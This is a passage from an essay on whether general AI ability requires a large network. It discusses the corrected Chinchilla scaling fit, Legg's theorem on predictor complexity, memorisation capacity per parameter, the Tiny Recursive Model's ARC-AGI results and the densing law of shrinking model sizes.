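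In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a chart published by Hoffmann's team and found that the team's original fitted values did not match them well. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors when they should have added them, which made their fitting software stop too early.

| | *E* | *A* | *a* | *B* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, 2022 | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
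| Corrected fit, 2024 | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

With the corrected values, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the second term by 10<sup>−0.348</sup>, or 0.45. The term falls from 0.36 at a billion parameters to 0.16 at 10 billion, 0.07 at 100 billion and 0.03 at a trillion. Adding parameters always helps, but each tenfold increase helps less than the one before.

Hoffmann's team also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.97, of which the limits on parameters and data each account for about 0.08. With the same data, ten times the parameters would lower the loss to 1.93, and unlimited parameters would lower it to 1.89. A loss of 1.97 is equivalent to choosing among 7.2 equally likely tokens on average, and unlimited parameters would reduce that only to 6.6.

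A smaller network can make up for its size with more data, up to a point. By the same formula, a network half as large as Chinchilla would need 2.6 times as much data to match its loss. One with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match that loss with any amount of data, because its second term alone would be too large. This supports the idea that ability requires a minimum size. But the minimum depends on *A* and *a*, which describe how well one design and one way of training use their parameters, so a better design would have a different minimum.

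The formula also has no threshold, though scores on a particular test can still rise abruptly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, found that scores stay close to guessing while the loss is high, then climb steeply and level off as it falls. Someone who looked only at the scores might conclude that the ability needs a certain number of parameters, when more data could have produced the same drop in loss.

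### What has changed since 2022

Researchers have found that the 2022 formula describes existing networks more reliably than it predicts new ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to small training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much computation. The predictions got worse as the difference in computation grew. *Skaling* (2026) compared the formula with a newer law. On one data set, the two were about equally good at predicting results far from the fitted data when they were fitted to all of the training runs. When they were fitted to only some of the runs, the newer law's errors were about a sixth as large as the formula's.

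The best balance between size and data also depends on the type of network. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that because *a* and *b* are nearly equal, the best ratio of data to parameters hardly changes as the training budget grows. For Chinchilla's type of network, it is about 20 tokens per parameter. But *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that networks that fill in a passage over several rounds, instead of writing it from left to right, do best when they are trained on 2.2 to 6.7 times more data and are correspondingly smaller.

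Developers now often ignore the ratio on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a small model is cheaper to use. GPT-3, an early large model, was trained on only one or two tokens per parameter. A 2024 version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

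Loss also doesn't capture everything a model learns, so two models that predict text equally well can still differ considerably in what they can do. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss measures a model before the later stage of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

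Even a large fall in loss can happen without a larger model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI solved its problems with scaling up and applied two years of accumulated research at the same time. Because OpenAI keeps its models' sizes secret, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from scaling up and how much came from the research.

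### Legg's theorem

Scaling laws summarize experiments, but a theorem also links generality to complexity. It appears in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) by Shane Legg, co-author of the best-known formal definition of intelligence. Legg considered programs that predict infinite sequences of zeros and ones. Such a predictor guesses each digit from the digits before it, and it "learns" the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. It may use unlimited time, memory and data.

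Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a description length of up to *n* bits must itself have a description length of at least about *n* bits. The proof constructs a sequence that defeats the predictor:

1. Take any predictor, *P*. Make the first digit the opposite of *P*'s first guess, the second digit the opposite of what *P* guesses after seeing the first, and so on. *P* gets every digit wrong.
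2. A program can generate this sequence by running *P* and reversing each guess, so the sequence's description is at most slightly longer than *P*'s.
3. If *P* can learn every sequence of up to *n* bits, then this one must need more than *n* bits. *P* must therefore be nearly that long itself.

Suppose *P* guesses 0 first and then always repeats the previous digit in the sequence. It will guess every digit wrong in the endless sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., which a child could continue. Legg also showed that the bound is nearly exact, because some predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits can learn all the sequences in question.

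The theorem shows that a kind of generality requires complexity, but it does not show that a generally intelligent machine must be as complex as a brain. Complexity here means description length, and a short program can generate an enormous network, as the genome does, so the theorem sets no minimum number of neurons or parameters.

The theorem is also about predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some length, and we have no reason to think that people can do this. If a person's guesses are computable, there is a sequence that the person could not learn either. A much simpler machine might still cope with everything people encounter. Legg showed that even a trivial predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated the beginning.

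Finally, the sequences that require long predictors are practically impossible to compute. Legg proved that one short, fixed program can learn every sequence whose *n*th digit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps to produce. By the 300th digit, that limit exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the program can learn any sequence that a real process is likely to generate. But it is far too slow to use, because it tries every program up to a certain length. A longer program with more built-in knowledge could be much faster, and this may be the best theoretical reason to expect capable systems to be complex. However, Legg's theorem puts no limit on a predictor's running time, so it doesn't establish how much complexity a fast system needs.

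### How much a parameter can store

A network's size limits how much it can remember. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and the whole string 704. Random strings contain no patterns, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers gave each network more and more strings until the number of bits it had memorised stopped rising.

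The limit was proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits each. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for every parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra bits stored no data. Morris and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

Other set-ups give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits in its own family of transformers.

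At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can memorise about 450 gigabytes. Turing thought a billion binary digits would be enough for the imitation game, and he estimated that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* held two billion. At the same rate, these would fit in about 280 million and 560 million parameters.

A network can be too small to do a task, though being large enough does not guarantee that it can. A network with a million 16-bit parameters cannot hold more than 16 million bits, however it is trained. If a task requires unrelated facts that take up more space than that, the network cannot do it from memory. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database. This argument from size to inability is sound because it identifies what the network would have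 to store and shows that it would not fit. But no person has memorised Wikidata either, and both people and machines can look things up. A small network with access to a database needs to know how to search it and what to do with the results.

Limited storage capacity may even encourage a network to learn general rules. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks memorised passages until they had no capacity left, and only then began to generalise. The researchers suggest that a network that cannot store each example separately has to share information between examples. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had about 500 training tokens for every bit it could store, so it could have stored only a small part of its training text word for word.

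### The Tiny Recursive Model

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle has two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People usually find the puzzles fairly easy, but for years AI systems did badly on them.

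Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, built a network for puzzles like these with only two layers and 7 million parameters, called the Tiny Recursive Model. It makes up for its size by using the same layers again and again:

1. The network starts with the puzzle, a first attempt at the answer, and a block of numbers that serves as scratch space.
2. It revises the scratch space six times, each time taking account of the puzzle and the current answer.
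3. It then uses the scratch space to revise the answer.
4. It goes through steps 2 and 3 three times to complete one round of improvement, and does 16 rounds.

The puzzle passes through the equivalent of 672 layers in total. Repeating layers like this also avoids the proved limits of fixed-depth networks.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
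| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary network of the same size as the one above | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not disclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| System built on Grok 4 for these puzzles | 1.7 trillion | 79.6% | 29.4% |

The Tiny Recursive Model did better than DeepSeek R1, a language model with about 96,000 times as many parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, lists the Tiny Recursive Model as winner of the first prize for papers. But Grok 4 did much better than the Tiny Recursive Model, so the largest models in the comparison were also the best.

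Making the network larger lowered the share of very hard Sudoku puzzles it solved, from 87.4% with two layers to 79.5% with four. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise too much when there is little training data, but says there is no theory yet to support this.

The model's predecessor in the table, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, had two networks that ran at different speeds. Its designers justified this partly by comparison with the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced the two networks with one, and this less brainlike model got better results with about a quarter of the parameters.

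The comparison with language models is less one-sided than the parameter counts suggest. The Tiny Recursive Model trained almost entirely on these puzzles, using up to 1,000 recoloured, rotated, reflected or shifted versions of each, and it learned a separate label for every version. A label can be learned only from the puzzle's own examples, so the model had to train on the worked examples of the test puzzles, though not on their answers. Each label is 512 numbers. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 versions of each, the labels for ARC-AGI-1 could total about 490 million numbers, and the count of 7 million parameters excludes them all. To answer a test puzzle, the model tried all 1,000 versions and chose the most common answer.

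#### One family of puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model would not be generally intelligent even with a perfect score. It turns one grid into another and cannot read a sentence, so, like Deep Blue, it can do only a narrow kind of task. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI. The design that was best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes, while the one that solved 85.3% of the mazes was worse at Sudoku. A generally intelligent system would not need a new design and new training for each task. The model shows that a network's score on a hard reasoning test can be a very poor guide to its size, but because it is not generally intelligent, it does not refute the claim that general intelligence needs a large network.

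General-purpose models have since overtaken it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2, according to LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI v2*, and There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2* dates the result to April 2026. By then the organisers had released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which the player has to work out the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

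These low scores soon stopped being good evidence of what language models cannot do. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system from July 2026 that scored 100% on the public demonstration games. In this system, a general-purpose model writes and tests a program that represents how each game works. Its developers could study the public games in advance, whereas GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 faced unpublished games, so the scores are not directly comparable. But the method greatly improved what a model could do with the parameters it already had.

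### The densing law

Language models have also been getting smaller for a given level of ability. Xiao and colleagues measured this with *capability density*. They trained a series of small reference models and used them to work out how large a reference model would have to be to match another model's test scores. Capability density is that size divided by the other model's actual size. A model with 4 billion parameters that did as well as a reference model with 12 billion would have a density of 3.

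They applied this to 29 open models, using five sets of questions on general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density doubled roughly every 3.3 months, which Xiao and colleagues named the "densing law". *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, an update from Tsinghua University, gives a doubling time of 3.5 months for February 2023 to April 2025. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of nearly 11 in a year.

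Xiao and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Some developers train their models on material that resembles the tests, which inflates both the scores and the density. The trend includes only the best model at each time, and its rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models. Much of the improvement came from more and better training data, so developers were partly replacing parameters with data, as the scaling formula allows. Shrinking an existing model usually lowered its density.

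The trend also cannot continue indefinitely. If the number of parameters needed to match Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion, kept halving every 3.5 months, one parameter would be enough in less than ten years. One of the five tests mostly measures factual knowledge, which a model has to store. Because each parameter can hold only a few bits, the trend for knowledge will stop well before then, but skills that depend on a few general rules may have more room for improvement.

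More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, though much of it is not strictly about size. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba reported that its Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters could rival its own 72-billion-parameter model from the year before. Alibaba was comparing its own products, however, and the smaller model could write out long reasoning before answering. AIMultiple tracked 99 models up to October 2026 and found that ability per unit of resources had roughly doubled since 2025, but its measure of resources included training computation and price as well as active parameters. BestHub's *Two‑Year‑Old Chinese Forecast Gains Global Consensus* reports that Meta's Muse Spark matched an earlier Meta model with less than a tenth of the training computation, but this does not show whether Muse Spark was smaller.

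### Why the threshold moves

A system that knows about many subjects needs enough capacity to store that knowledge, or a way to look it up. A network with a few thousand parameters and no outside memory therefore cannot have general ability. But this requirement does not show that general ability takes anything like 100 trillion parameters, because the number needed also depends on the training data, the training method, the network's design and how many steps the network may take before it answers.

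All of these can change quickly. Someone who concluded from Mistral-7B in September 2023 that its test scores required 7 billion parameters would have been proved wrong about four months later, when a model with 2.4 billion parameters scored about as well. A larger threshold might last longer, but nobody could say how long without knowing what better training will achieve. If a critic lowers the threshold after each such result, it only records the smallest network that has succeeded so far.
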